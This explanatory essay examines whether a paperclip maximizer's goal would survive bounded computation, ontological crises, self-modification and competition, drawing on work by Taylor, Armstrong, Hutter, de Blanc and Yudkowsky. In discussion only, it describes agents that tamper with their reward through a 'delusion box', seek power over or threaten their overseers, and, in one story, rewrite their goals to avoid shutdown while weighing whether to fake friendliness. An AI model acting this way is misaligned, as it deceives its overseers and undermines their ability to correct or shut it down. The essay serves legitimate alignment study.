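Taylor infers that if an agent's beliefs change as it gets more intelligent, its goals are unlikely to be independent of its intelligence. Smarter people would revise their views about what the aliens would pay for and what counts as a paperclip. She considers this argument weaker than her argument from bounded rationality. A defender can answer that a programmer's written record could be evidence of a goal, as well as the agent's behaviour. A defender can also answer that two agents who make all the same choices are equally dangerous.

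### Good plans instead of the best plan

Nobody could find the best plan for making paperclips. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 100 steps has 10^100 possible sequences, more than any physical computer could examine one by one. If pursuing a goal required finding the best plan, making paperclips would be as infeasible as the SHA512 goal.

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that real decision-makers do not work this way. He wrote that a player "needs only to look for a 'good' move" (quoted in *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, 2025). Chess programs beat every human player without working out perfect play. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies Simon's idea to current AI agents, which generally can't compute an optimal policy over all possible futures and instead produce a course of action that seems adequate.

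*General agents contain world models* (2025) defines "good enough" precisely, using two numbers to describe a bounded agent. The first is how far the agent's chance of achieving a goal may fall below a perfect agent's, and the second is the complexity of the hardest goals this guarantee covers. With a permitted shortfall of 20%, for instance, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that a perfect agent would achieve 90% of the time. A limit on computation means a larger shortfall or a lower ceiling on complexity, but neither makes the goal more modest. If the best possible plan would turn the Earth into a trillion tonnes of paperclips and the agent finds one that makes 400 billion tonnes, the outcome is little better for people.

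Simon used "satisficing" to mean accepting what is good enough. The word can make an agent sound safer than it is, because it can describe either an agent that stops searching when it finds a good plan or one that stops wanting more when it reaches a good result. An agent that spends an hour comparing factory designs, builds the best one it has found, and starts on the next factory has limited its search, but its goal is still open-ended. An agent that decides a million paperclips are enough has a capped goal. Limits on computation force every agent to cut its searches short, but they don't force any agent to cap its goal.

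### Armstrong's ideal designer

Armstrong asks whether agents with almost any goal could run on real hardware. He imagines a super-agent with unlimited computing power and a goal G that must design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve G there. It could compare all the programs that fit on real computers and choose the most effective. The super-agent is impossible, but if the program it picks would work, that program is possible whether or not anybody ever finds it.

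According to Armstrong, anyone who denies the thesis for G must also accept that even a designer with unlimited intelligence and time would fail to make an efficient agent with that goal. Armstrong counts a society as a kind of algorithm, so they must accept that a rich and highly motivated society, human or alien, couldn't achieve G either. They must also accept that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, could never produce a highly efficient agent with this goal.

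Armstrong thinks the claim about a society's own efforts contradicts everything we know about human nature. For paperclips it is plainly false, since people make them in enormous numbers. But the list is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because Armstrong says the later claims follow from the first, that no efficient real-world program can have the goal, and only illustrate how strong it is. In the thought experiment, a perfect designer finds the best program there is for G, but for the SHA512 goal even the best program would be useless. The argument therefore shows that a real program can be as good as the hardware and the goal allow, but we would still have to establish separately for each goal whether that is any good.

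A critic could also ask whether the best program for making paperclips would want paperclips. It might want payment or praise, and make paperclips to get it. Armstrong's working definition avoids this problem by treating an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A system that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances therefore has ice cream among its goals, and the designer's program has goal G. This is enough for anyone worried about paperclip factories using up the world's steel, but not for someone who doubts the strong thesis, which also concerns whether the agent needs some odd internal arrangement.

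Two of Armstrong's other constructions separate judging whether a goal is being met from finding ways to meet it. In one, a simple part of a program threatens to erase the rest unless it makes progress towards G. That part needn't be clever, because it only has to check whether its goals are being met. In the other, a human-level AI with goal G consults an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions. The AI asks what each possible action would lead to and picks the one that best achieves G. The oracle supplies the intelligence, so changing the AI's goal doesn't make the oracle any worse at predicting.

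### AIXI and the trouble with paperclips

These constructions rely on some part that can recognize success. Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical agent with unlimited computing power, shows how much work that can hide. AIXI acts in cycles. In each one it outputs an action, then receives an observation and a number called the reward. It doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every program *q* that could have produced its inputs so far, and gives each one the weight

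2^(−length of *q* in bits)

so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. AIXI discards programs whose outputs conflict with what it has observed. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward over its lifetime, on the assumption that it will go on choosing in the same way.

Armstrong calls AIXI the best agent in theory among those that maximize a reward signal. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no agent gets a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted as above, but another agent may do better in a particular environment. The weights also depend on the language in which the programs are written. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that AIXI can get close to the lowest possible intelligence score if that score uses a different language from AIXI's own. Armstrong's argument requires only that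 some such agent be very capable whatever earns it rewards, so it can still hold if some languages are bad choices, as long as others are good.

No computer can run AIXI. Hutter therefore designed AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits and gives each at most *t* steps of computing per cycle. Before it starts, it searches through all possible proofs up to a certain length for programs that provably never overstate the reward they can expect. In each cycle it runs them all and takes the action recommended by whichever one claims the highest reward. The work per cycle is of the order of

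*t* × 2^*l*

For programs of just 100 bits, about as much as a dozen typed characters, the second factor is about 10^30. Hutter accepts that AIXItl could run in toy environments at best. His result proves that a finite computer could pursue a maximizing goal, but not that people could build one big enough.

Yudkowsky asks why this kind of gap between ideal and practical agents should favour kindness. Someone who thinks that only benevolent agents have practical versions must believe that engineers can find efficient ways to work out which policies protect all sapient life, but not which policies make the most paperclips. He knows of no reason to expect that. His argument works well against the hope that limited computing power will make AI kind, but it doesn't show that either agent has a practical version.

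AIXItl also can't pursue just any goal. Armstrong says that anyone can turn a measurable goal into a reward signal, and sets aside the difficulties of measurement in a footnote. Yudkowsky points out that AIXItl can pursue only goals that are direct functions of its sensory data. Suppose engineers connect it to a camera that counts paperclips and gives one unit of reward for each. It will make paperclips if that is the best way to get reward, but if it could get more by holding a picture of a paperclip mountain in front of the camera, it would do that instead.

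Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that such agents would choose to deceive themselves. They give the agent a "delusion box", a device that can replace its observations with any others. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let *P* be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and *r* the average reward it can expect without using it. Using the box is worth at least *P*, and not using it is worth at most

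*r* × *P* + (1 − *P*)

If *r* is 0.6 and *P* is 0.9, the box is worth at least 0.9 and honest work at most 0.64. The box is certain to be worth more once *P* passes about 0.71, and the agent can raise *P* by exploring. Hutter had expected AIXI not to tamper with its own reward, because tampering would probably not help it survive in the long term.

AIXI's reward is hard to replace with a count of paperclips because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs. One might represent the world as particles and another as waves, and neither needs a variable labelled "paperclips". The agent needs a way to find the paperclips inside whichever program fits its observations. The *diamond maximizer* page presents this as an unsolved problem even for an agent with a vast computer and an exact definition of diamond. The constant in Taylor's formula has to include the code that connects a goal to a mind, and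 nobody has written a fully general version of that code for goals about the outside world.

Several proposals offer partial solutions. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* lets a utility function score everything that happens inside each hypothetical program, instead of scoring the reward. It assumes that utility has upper and lower limits, since otherwise the expected score might be infinite or undefined. Each extra bit halves a program's weight but can far more than double the number of paperclips the program describes. For example, if the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 and the paperclip counts are 4, 16 and 64, the products are 2, 4 and 8, and the total grows without limit if the pattern continues. This is a valid mathematical objection to utility that rises in proportion to the number of paperclips, but it doesn't rule out open-ended goals. If *n* is the number of paperclips, a utility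 of *n* / (*n* + 1 trillion) never reaches 1, but another paperclip always raises it.

*save the princess a tale of aixi and utility* identifies a deeper problem with scoring hypothetical worlds. The method works if the world is simpler than the agent. If the world is at least as complex as the agent, none of the agent's programs simulates the world's true state, so the utility function never scores the real world. Real agents have this problem because they are part of the world. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* explains that AIXI's hypotheses instead separate the agent from the world by a barrier that only sensory and action data can cross.

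*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions and proves that an optimal policy exists for them. But these functions score the agent's history of actions and perceptions, so they do not by themselves identify paperclips in the world. Hibbard's own solution is for the agent to first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from that model. Its designers supply specifications, such as descriptions and pictures, and the agent matches them to structures it has learned. He demonstrates this in two simple examples but does not prove it in general, and he accepts that a specification might match nothing. The approach is more promising for an agent that already has a concept of paperclips, though the agent also has to keep track of paperclips if its concepts change.

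None of this makes AIXItl safe. The design excludes paperclips as a final goal but keeps reward, and an agent can always use more resources to make its reward larger, longer-lasting or more certain. Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI's drive for reward would arguably lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever kind of reward they chose. Hutter had already warned in 2003 that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them.

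### Do limited agents have utility functions at all?

Taylor's strongest argument from computation is that most agents don't have utility functions. Economists often describe rational agents using the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent acts as though it were maximizing expected utility if its preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions. In a complex world, nobody has enough computing power to do this exactly. Taylor therefore says that anyone who argues for orthogonality by starting with a utility function has already assumed an extremely high level of intelligence.

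Taylor thinks that agents come closer to having utility functions as they become more intelligent, because inconsistent preferences lead to losses. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for any swap it likes. A trader can take it through all three swaps again and again, collecting three pence each time. A very intelligent agent would presumably stop accepting these trades. Taylor therefore argues that it is awkward to combine low intelligence with a utility function, or high intelligence with preferences that are far from fitting one. This would make the strong thesis false, and she thinks it also casts doubt on the weak one.

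Some of the literature on bounded rationality supports her. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) quotes the economist Reinhard Selten's warning that bounded rationality "should not be confused with optimization under cognitive constraints". One reason is that an agent trying to make the best use of its thinking time has to decide how long to think, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Simon's decision-maker also sets a separate minimum for each thing it cares about. Someone looking for a job might want a certain salary and a short commute, and accept the first offer that has both, without combining them into one score.

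Other researchers keep the utility function and limit only the computation. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) leaves the agent's utility function and initial beliefs unchanged, and examines whether any practical algorithm could carry out the decisions they call for. A weak chess program, for example, has an exact rule for scoring a finished game but can look only a limited number of moves ahead. The regress doesn't remove such a goal either, because the program can stop thinking after a fixed time and still try to win, though without any guarantee that it thought for the ideal length of time.

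Taylor could answer that a scoring rule in the code is not enough, because the program's estimates may be so inconsistent that no single utility function fits all its choices. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes one way to credit such an agent with a goal anyway, proposed by Vanessa Kosoy. It compares the length of the goal's description with the length of the simplest policy that serves the goal at least as well as the agent does. If the description is very short and the policy is very long, the goal explains a lot about the agent. By this standard, a system that ran thousands of factories and nearly always chose the option with more paperclips would count as strongly goal-directed, even if its choices were sometimes inconsistent. A system that relied on learned shortcuts might score lower.

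Taylor also models bounded reasoning with logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. Many small programs bet on the statements, a theorem prover gradually settles the bets, and the prices in this betting market serve as the probabilities. If the system's goal is a symbol in its mathematical language, its judgements about what the symbol implies will change as it computes for longer. Taylor finds no clear division between these changing beliefs and a fixed goal.

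How much this matters depends on how completely the goal is specified. An agent that maximizes the output of a short counting program revises its estimates of that output as it thinks further, but the program stays the same. When the goal is a vague instruction, further thought also settles what the instruction means. Taylor expects even a paperclip maximizer to face questions about what its goal means, because it will eventually find objects that might or might not count as paperclips.

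Her argument is little reassurance about very capable agents. She finds it awkward to combine high intelligence with preferences that are far from fitting any utility function, and she expects an extremely intelligent agent to act like a maximizer. But she denies that such an agent will still be maximizing whatever it roughly wanted when it was weaker.

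## Does such a goal survive a better understanding of the world?

Taylor doubts that an agent would keep its goal as it became more intelligent, partly because it would come to describe the world in different concepts. Any goal is defined in terms of some concepts, and the agent's best theory may later not include them. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model consists of everyday objects, and its utility function scores arrangements of them. Then a prankster replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics. The new model contains particles but no coins, so the utility function returns an error and the robot crashes.

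A paperclip maximizer that broke down like this would be no threat. But a capable agent might instead carry on with a slightly different idea of what a paperclip is. Such a change of ontology need not involve new physics. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* predicts that a diamond maximizer would run into trouble much sooner, when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds in its own memory.

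### Matching an old model to a new one

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes one method for repairing such a goal. The agent has an old model, in which its utility function is defined, and a new model that it considers more accurate. Each model has a finite number of states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the state determines the probabilities of what the agent observes. Both models have the same possible actions and observations, so the method can use these to match one model to the other.

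The method looks for a table that translates each new state *s* into probabilities φ(*o* | *s*) over the old states *o*. The utility of a new state is then an average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × U_old(*o*)

De Blanc tests a table by using it to translate a state in the new model into the old model, predicting with the old model what an action will do, and translating the prediction back with a second table. The result should be close to the new model's prediction. The method also makes this comparison in the other direction and adds similar ones for observations. It quantifies each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A computer then adjusts both tables to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

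De Blanc tried an example in which an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. No exact translation exists, because crossing the corridor now takes four steps instead of three. The best tables from ten runs match each end to the same end, and the new second and fourth squares to the old second and third. They give the new middle square a probability of 0.503 of being the old second square and 0.496 of being the old third. The agent's goal is preserved, with a score of 1 for the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else.

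The goal carries over so cleanly because the agent can see the ends. Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand on the second square from the left. The same table gives the new second square a score of 1 and the middle square 0.503, so an agent that used to care about only one square now gets about half the full score for standing next to it.

The old goal did not make the middle square worth half. That number depends on how mismatch is measured and how much weight each comparison gets. It can also depend on chance, because the search starts from random tables, improves them in small steps, and can get stuck at different answers. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it needs too much computation for large models.

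### Why Taylor thinks values move with intelligence

Taylor argues that more intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies, and that the natural way to state a utility function is in terms of some ontology. Intelligence therefore affects the utility function through the ontology, so the two are not independent. She thinks this contradicts the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. It might also contradict the weak form, if some values don't fit any realistic picture of the world.

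Taylor observes that new theories in physics haven't simply agreed with the old ones and added detail, which would have made translating a goal easy. Fitting old concepts onto new ones takes some "warping", she says. De Blanc measures the warping and minimizes it, but Taylor sees no reason to trust any particular measure. Choosing one seems to her more like having a preference than being rational. She would change her mind if somebody found a satisfactory solution.

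Taylor uses the paperclip as an example of a concept with a limited range. She suggests that paperclips seem most relevant at an intermediate level of intelligence, near the human level, and become less natural above it. A mouse has no use for the concept, and a mind that thought in quantum fields might not have much use for it either.

The lower limit is plausible, but the upper one is doubtful. Physicists have had quantum field theory for about a century and still use the concept of a paperclip. A capable agent would probably keep concepts at many scales too, because nobody can design an aeroplane particle by particle. According to Arbital, a realistic diamond maximizer would probably think about wings when it does aerodynamics and about atoms when it does chemistry, though nobody has worked out how to combine such layers in a theory of probability. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*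 argues against "reductive utility", roughly the view that preferences must apply to complete physical descriptions of the universe. If that view is wrong, a discovery about the lowest level needn't affect a goal about paperclips.

Some concepts are mathematically guaranteed to carry over from one model of the world to another. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different concepts. It proves that the first agent can be sure the second's concepts contain enough information to work out one of its own only if that concept meets two conditions. Once you know the concept, the separate parts of what you observe give no further information about one another, and you can also work the concept out from any one part alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. You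 can work it out from any chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one chunk give no information about a distant one. So any theory of gases that fully explains how the chunks are related, even an alien's, must contain enough information to work out the temperature.

This is encouraging for some goals. De Blanc worried about an agent that wants to keep a room at a certain temperature and then learns quantum physics, but temperature is a clear example of a concept that survives. The theorem gives less assurance about paperclips, since a short length of a paperclip is just wire. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that concepts of the kind the theorem covers don't always exist. They also assume that the two agents already agree in their predictions, so the guarantee covers only matters that the less intelligent agent had already got right.

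### What happens to the paperclips

Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible, and its model of the world is a list of objects, some labeled "paperclip". The agent then adopts a theory in which everything is a pattern in quantum fields. It can't recover its goal by counting things at the lowest level. Wolfram (2017) explains in *The Practical Business of Ontology* that in quantum field theory one can't even "count elementary particles" in a simple way, because of complications such as virtual particles.

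The agent could translate its goal into the terms of its new understanding. It already has one process that turns its observations into a list of objects and another that turns the list into a score. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay suggests combining the two into one process that scores the world directly, whatever the world consists of. The agent would learn that what it calls paperclips are certain field patterns, and keep making them. It would still prefer a plan for a trillion paperclips to a plan for a billion. The work of translation might put it at a disadvantage against rivals, but it would want as much matter and energy as before.

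Translation leaves borderline cases that the old label didn't settle. Arbital gives the example of a diamond maximizer that discovers neutrons and has to decide whether carbon includes carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. An agent could settle such cases arbitrarily. Suppose a paperclip maximizer tosses a coin to decide whether a paperclip may weigh a microgram or must weigh at least a gram. A tonne of steel makes a trillion of the small ones or a million of the large ones. A maximizer makes whatever qualifying object takes the fewest resources, so the coin toss could determine what fills the universe. Under either rule, though, two tonnes of steel make twice as many paperclips as one.

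The page *diamond maximizer* says any crisp definition will do, as long as it doesn't reach an unexpected maximum at something people wouldn't call diamond. People whose surroundings would become raw material have no reason to care even about that. An arbitrary definition would reduce the agent's demand for resources only if it happened to limit how many things could count. If only paperclips made before the discovery counted, the agent would preserve those, but it would still have a motive to build very strong defences. If a paperclip counted only while holding a human being's papers together, the agent would need human beings, and might arrange for there to be a great many of them, in conditions they wouldn't like.

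A paperclip maximizer could also adopt a related goal. *Value systematization* describes how an agent might come to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. The maximizer might decide that it had really valued bent metal, or durable order of any kind. A broader goal gives it more uses for matter, and the essay presents this process as the most plausible way for advanced AI to acquire goals that give it a reason to take over. A related goal can also be narrower. The agent might conclude that paperclips mattered because they kept somebody's papers tidy, and turn to that instead. Its demand for resources could therefore rise or collapse, depending on why it thought paperclips mattered.

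*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* argues that drift of this kind is unavoidable for any mind capable of pioneering science. It says that people get through upheavals in their world view because a brain holds many loosely connected perspectives with somewhat different aims, and some of these survive. It also says that an AI that clung to paperclips would be too rigid to make the discoveries it needed to escape human control. The argument fails if a mind can get through such upheavals in another way, and Wei Dai describes one. People mostly keep their everyday concepts and values, and use the equations of physics when they need a better prediction. An AI could presumably do the same. Even if the argument holds, it offers little reassurance, because the essay predicts that the paperclip maximizer would drift into some other, possibly alien, goal "before they eat the universe".

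Finally, the agent might lose its goal, as the coin-collecting robot did. The wiki entry *ontological crisis* accepts that an AI that could no longer make sense of the world would be harmless. But an agent can become almost certain that paperclips don't exist and still act. Suppose it counts only things that are paperclips at the most basic level of reality, and is 99.9999% sure that there can't be any. Every plan scores zero in the worlds without them, so its expected utility is

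EU(*a*) = 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × V(*a*)

where V(*a*) is the expected score of the plan if such paperclips are possible after all. Every plan's score has shrunk by a factor of a million compared with V, so plans keep the order that V gives them. The agent now acts entirely for the sake of the one world in a million where its old concepts were right.

Arbital describes an agent like this, a diamond maximizer that can only believe in universes made of indivisible atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its best explanation is that a giant computer made of such atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding it the output. It then tries to make diamonds outside the simulation. Arbital makes no firm prediction about its behavior, but the agent could easily seek a lot of energy and computing power to look for a way to affect the outside world.

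A goal with several parts can also lose just one of them. If the agent valued each staple at a thousandth of a paperclip, and the two took about the same resources to make, it would ignore staples for as long as it could make paperclips. If paperclips were then removed from its goal, it would become a staple maximizer.

For a paperclip maximizer, losing the goal completely seems the least likely outcome, because the agent has learned only what paperclips are made of and can still find them. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, distinguishes changes in a model's level of detail, such as the move from atoms to subatomic particles, from goals that rest on a mistake, such as finding a sister who never existed. Tegmark's AI, which wants souls to go to heaven, has a goal that rests on a mistake.

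### Rescuing a goal

Yudkowsky proposes that when people learn that something they value consists of something else, they should by default feel about the second thing as they felt about the first. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* illustrates this with heat. Suppose people valued warmth in the world for its own sake, and then learned that heat is just the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because the universe contains no heat at the basic level, but Yudkowsky recommends that they accept that the moving particles are heat and go on wanting it.

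Values based on a false theory may need a different fix. Suppose someone had decided that caloric, the fluid scientists once thought heat was, was valuable. Arbital suggests going back to the liking for warmth that came before the theory and attaching that to the particles. It would be odd to start valuing caloric's nearest real equivalent, such as electricity, instead.

This is advice about what to value, and it doesn't predict what an agent will do. Arbital grants that an agent that has stopped caring about warmth is just as consistent as one that cares about moving particles, and that neither wants to become the other. So an intelligent agent that learns what paperclips consist of may keep valuing them or stop, depending on how its design or training has disposed it to handle new concepts.

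Engineers who wanted to build in the right disposition would have no instructions to follow, because according to Arbital, nobody has even a candidate formula for reattaching an old utility function to a new model. A commenter on the page thinks this difficulty comes from the toy example, in which programmers define diamond by hand inside a particular model of the world. If an AI instead learned a concept from experience, it could relearn the concept the same way after its model of physics changed. That fits present-day language models fairly well, since they learn their concepts from data, but the relearned concept might not cover exactly the same cases.

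### Energy, computation and reward

Goals about basic physical quantities may need less translation. Tegmark argues that, of the goals people can now program, only those stated purely in physical quantities such as energy and entropy are certain to stay well defined however intelligent an AI becomes. This worries him because he sees humans as a historical accident, not the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics, so an AI with such a goal could probably achieve it better without them. If he is right, goals about energy would survive changes in an AI's ontology that goals about souls or meaning would not.

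"Certain" is too strong, however. Tegmark's list includes arrangements of particles, and Wolfram says one can't always count particles. Entropy depends on which microscopic details one chooses to ignore. Relativity revised the concept of energy by making mass a form of it, and physicists have no generally accepted definition of the total energy of an expanding universe. An agent that wanted to control as much energy as possible would therefore meet hard cases on the scale of the cosmos, but not at a power station, because any better theory of energy has to agree with the present one about how much a power station produces.

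A goal about computations may hold up better, since the mathematical definition of a program doesn't depend on the laws of physics. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, describes an agent whose hypotheses cover both computations and physical states. The hypotheses can use different basic physical concepts, and a mathematical rule determines which computations each physical universe runs. A later article on the theory, *non monotonic infra bayesian physicalism*, explains that computations are fundamental for such an agent and determine its rewards. A goal such as running one program as many times as possible would therefore not need a new definition if the agent's understanding of physics changed. The difficulty would instead be in the rule that decides which physical events count as running the program. A mistake in that rule could change what the agent builds, but the agent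 would still have a use for every computer it could get.

A reward signal avoids the problem in another way. De Blanc points out that an agent's possible observations stay the same when its theory of the world changes, so a goal defined by observations, such as AIXI's, needs no translation. But de Blanc leaves open what should happen when somebody replaces the agent's sensors, and an agent that can upgrade its own hardware would have to decide which incoming signal was now its reward. Even if it chose arbitrarily, it could still want resources to protect and increase that signal.

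Taylor expects reflection to make an agent's values more mathematically natural. That could make matters worse, since energy and computation are more natural quantities than paperclips and more directly useful for gaining power. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* suggests that intelligent minds may drift towards keeping as many future options open as possible. An agent with that final goal would want power for its own sake.

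### What the agent makes and what it takes

A change of concepts can thus alter almost everything about what an open-ended agent makes, but it reduces the agent's demand for matter and energy only if the new goal happens to be capped, restrained or empty. Similarly, *the fraught voyage of aligned novelty* argues that minds gaining a great deal of new understanding are likely to have large effects on the world, but that existing ideas about values don't explain what determines the direction of those effects.

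An agent may lose its restraints more easily than its desires, because restraints often depend on concepts of people. Arbital compares the puzzle about carbon-14 with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, which complete knowledge of chimpanzee brains would not answer. Wei Dai doubts that everyday concepts of oneself and others could cope with minds that copy themselves many times or merge into groups. The agent in the earlier example wants paperclips but loses a quadrillion points if it takes anything somebody else is using. If its concept of "paperclip" survives a major revision of its understanding of the world but its concept of "somebody" does not, it will want as much steel as before, but the penalty will never apply because it will no longer recognize anyone it could be stealing from.

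## Does such a goal survive self-modification and competition?

An agent that revises its concepts can change its goal as a side effect. If it can also rewrite its own program, it could change its goal on purpose. Competition could eliminate narrow goals even if no agent chose to give one up, because agents with narrow goals might keep losing to others. Whether this would make anyone safer depends on which goals replaced the narrow ones.

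### Gandhi and the pills

Yudkowsky gives the standard argument that an intelligent agent would keep its goal. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does, so he expects to commit murders if he takes it. He doesn't want anybody murdered, so he refuses. He might approve of the murders afterwards, but he has to decide with the values he has now.

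A paperclip maximizer would turn down a chance to become a protector of all sapient life for the same reason. If it expects to make a trillion paperclips with its present goal and only a million as a protector, it keeps its present goal. A goal is reflectively stable if an agent keeps it when it can rewrite itself.

An intelligent agent would probably notice that it wants paperclips only because of an accident in its training. This wouldn't lead Yudkowsky's agent to change its goal, because it evaluates new decision-making code by how many paperclips the code will lead to, without considering whether the goal is justified. Similarly, parents don't usually stop loving their children when they learn that they love them because evolution favoured loving parents.

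The argument assumes the agent can predict what a change will do to its goal. The British philosopher Nick Land, who rejects the orthogonality thesis, altered the example to remove this assumption. In his version, the pill will make Gandhi far more intelligent, but it may also change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land thinks this is the choice a self-improving mind really faces, and he favours taking the pill.

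A maximizer can treat Land's pill as a gamble. Suppose a weak paperclip maximizer expects to make a million paperclips without the pill, and a trillion if it takes the pill and its goal survives. It should take the pill if its goal has more than a one in a million chance of surviving. So an agent with an open-ended goal might knowingly risk that goal to get smarter, and lose it. An agent with a capped goal that is already 99% sure of success has almost nothing to gain from the pill. A maximizer also has less reason to take the pill as it gets stronger, because each further increase in intelligence multiplies its output by less. And if no rival forces it to hurry, it can wait until it has learned to upgrade itself more safely.

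### Successors that an agent can trust

An agent that wants to keep its goal must also determine whether a rewritten version of itself will keep it. Researchers call agents that can do this "tiling agents" because each version approves a successor with the same goal, like identical tiles covering a floor.

The difficulty is clearest in an agent that acts only when it can prove that an action serves its goal. Suppose it wants to build a successor that uses the same rules of proof. The successor will act only if it proves that an action serves the goal, so the agent could trust it if it could show that whatever the successor proves is true. But the agent can't show this. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent system of this kind can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. The agent can't yet prove that the successor's future actions are good, since it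 is building the successor to find them. It can prove that a successor with weaker rules of proof is reliable, but that successor can do the same only for one with still weaker rules.

Researchers made progress by letting agents be uncertain about mathematics. According to Yudkowsky, the latest designs as of early 2017 could reason about themselves completely while keeping their goals, but their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of size *n* takes 2^(2^*n*) steps, size 5 takes about 4 billion steps and size 10 takes about 10^308, which no physical computer could perform.

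These designs work with any utility function, so they don't support the idea that only kind agents can trust themselves. They don't show whether an agent with realistic computing power can trust itself, and Yudkowsky reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, takes seriously the possibility that only some tractable goals are stable in such agents. A bounded paperclip maximizer could test a successor before handing over control, as engineers test software, but it might miss a flaw and end up with a successor that has a different goal.

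### Changing a goal to make a deal

Bostrom accepted that an agent can sometimes serve its goal best by changing it. If others can inspect an agent's goals, they may refuse to deal with it because they can see that it would break its word. The agent could then signal that it is trustworthy by adopting a final goal of keeping its word and letting them check. Others may also have preferences about what the agent wants, and reward or punish it accordingly.

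Miller and colleagues build on these cases to argue against orthogonality. They expect an agent to change its utility function mainly when three conditions hold: it expects the change to leave it better off by its old standards, it cares how others will treat it, and those others can at least partly observe the change. In their example, an AI promises to reward Alice if she plays Nice. Once she has, the AI would gain nothing by rewarding her. Alice foresees this and plays Mean.

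Suppose Alice's cooperation is worth 100 paperclips to the AI and the reward it promises her uses up 10. If the AI visibly rewrites its utility function to subtract 50 for a broken promise, Alice can see that it will keep its promise, and the AI ends up with 90 more paperclips. An agent that deals with the same people repeatedly might not need to do this, because it would want to protect its reputation. But Miller and colleagues note that an agent able to rewrite itself has less to lose by cheating. It could cheat once, then change its utility function to win back people's trust, so people have less reason to rely on its reputation.

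They also tell a story about a paperclip maximizer that reaches human-level intelligence and realizes that its programmers will probably switch it off. It rewrites itself to care equally about paperclips and what the programmers want. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 10% chance of surviving with its old goal and would then make a trillion paperclips. With the new goal, it has a 90% chance of surviving but would make half as many. The old goal gives an expected 100 billion paperclips and the new one 450 billion, so it adopts the new goal.

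If it could fake the change convincingly, it would expect 900 billion. The AI in the story later reflects that its best option would have been to fool people into thinking it was friendly. It worries that its earlier self planted a hidden mechanism to restore the old goal, and uses a lot of computing power to look for one. If the change is real, though, the AI has the same reason to protect its new goal as Gandhi has to refuse the first pill, so it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

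A dangerous goal can become safer this way, but only if people make the deal while they can still switch the AI off and can tell whether its goal has really changed. Checking this would be hard with a neural network, which has no separate component where they could look up its utility function.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) gives a more extreme example. A stronger AI captures a paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor will destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it can find if the maximizer refuses, but will build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if it obeys. The maximizer calculates that obedience leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Häggström adds that the threat may not work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, a controversial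 approach partly intended to make agents immune to blackmail. Would-be blackmailers have less reason to threaten an agent if they can predict that it will refuse.

How much of its original goal an AI keeps depends on how many other powerful agents it faces and how strong they are. Miller and colleagues think that an AI far stronger than everyone else has no need to change its goal, so the orthogonality thesis applies to it in full. An AI that faces a few powerful agents will probably make some changes. If there are many AIs of similar strength and any that falls slightly behind is unlikely to survive, each will give up almost all of its original goal. The survivors will end up with nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing one another.

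### Would a general intelligence question its goal?

In all these cases the agent changes its goal because doing so serves its old goal. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that a superintelligence might instead change its goal because it saw that the goal was bad. They think the argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. They argue that general intelligence includes ethical reasoning, so an AI that surpassed people at it would surely see that killing everyone for the sake of paperclips is wrong.

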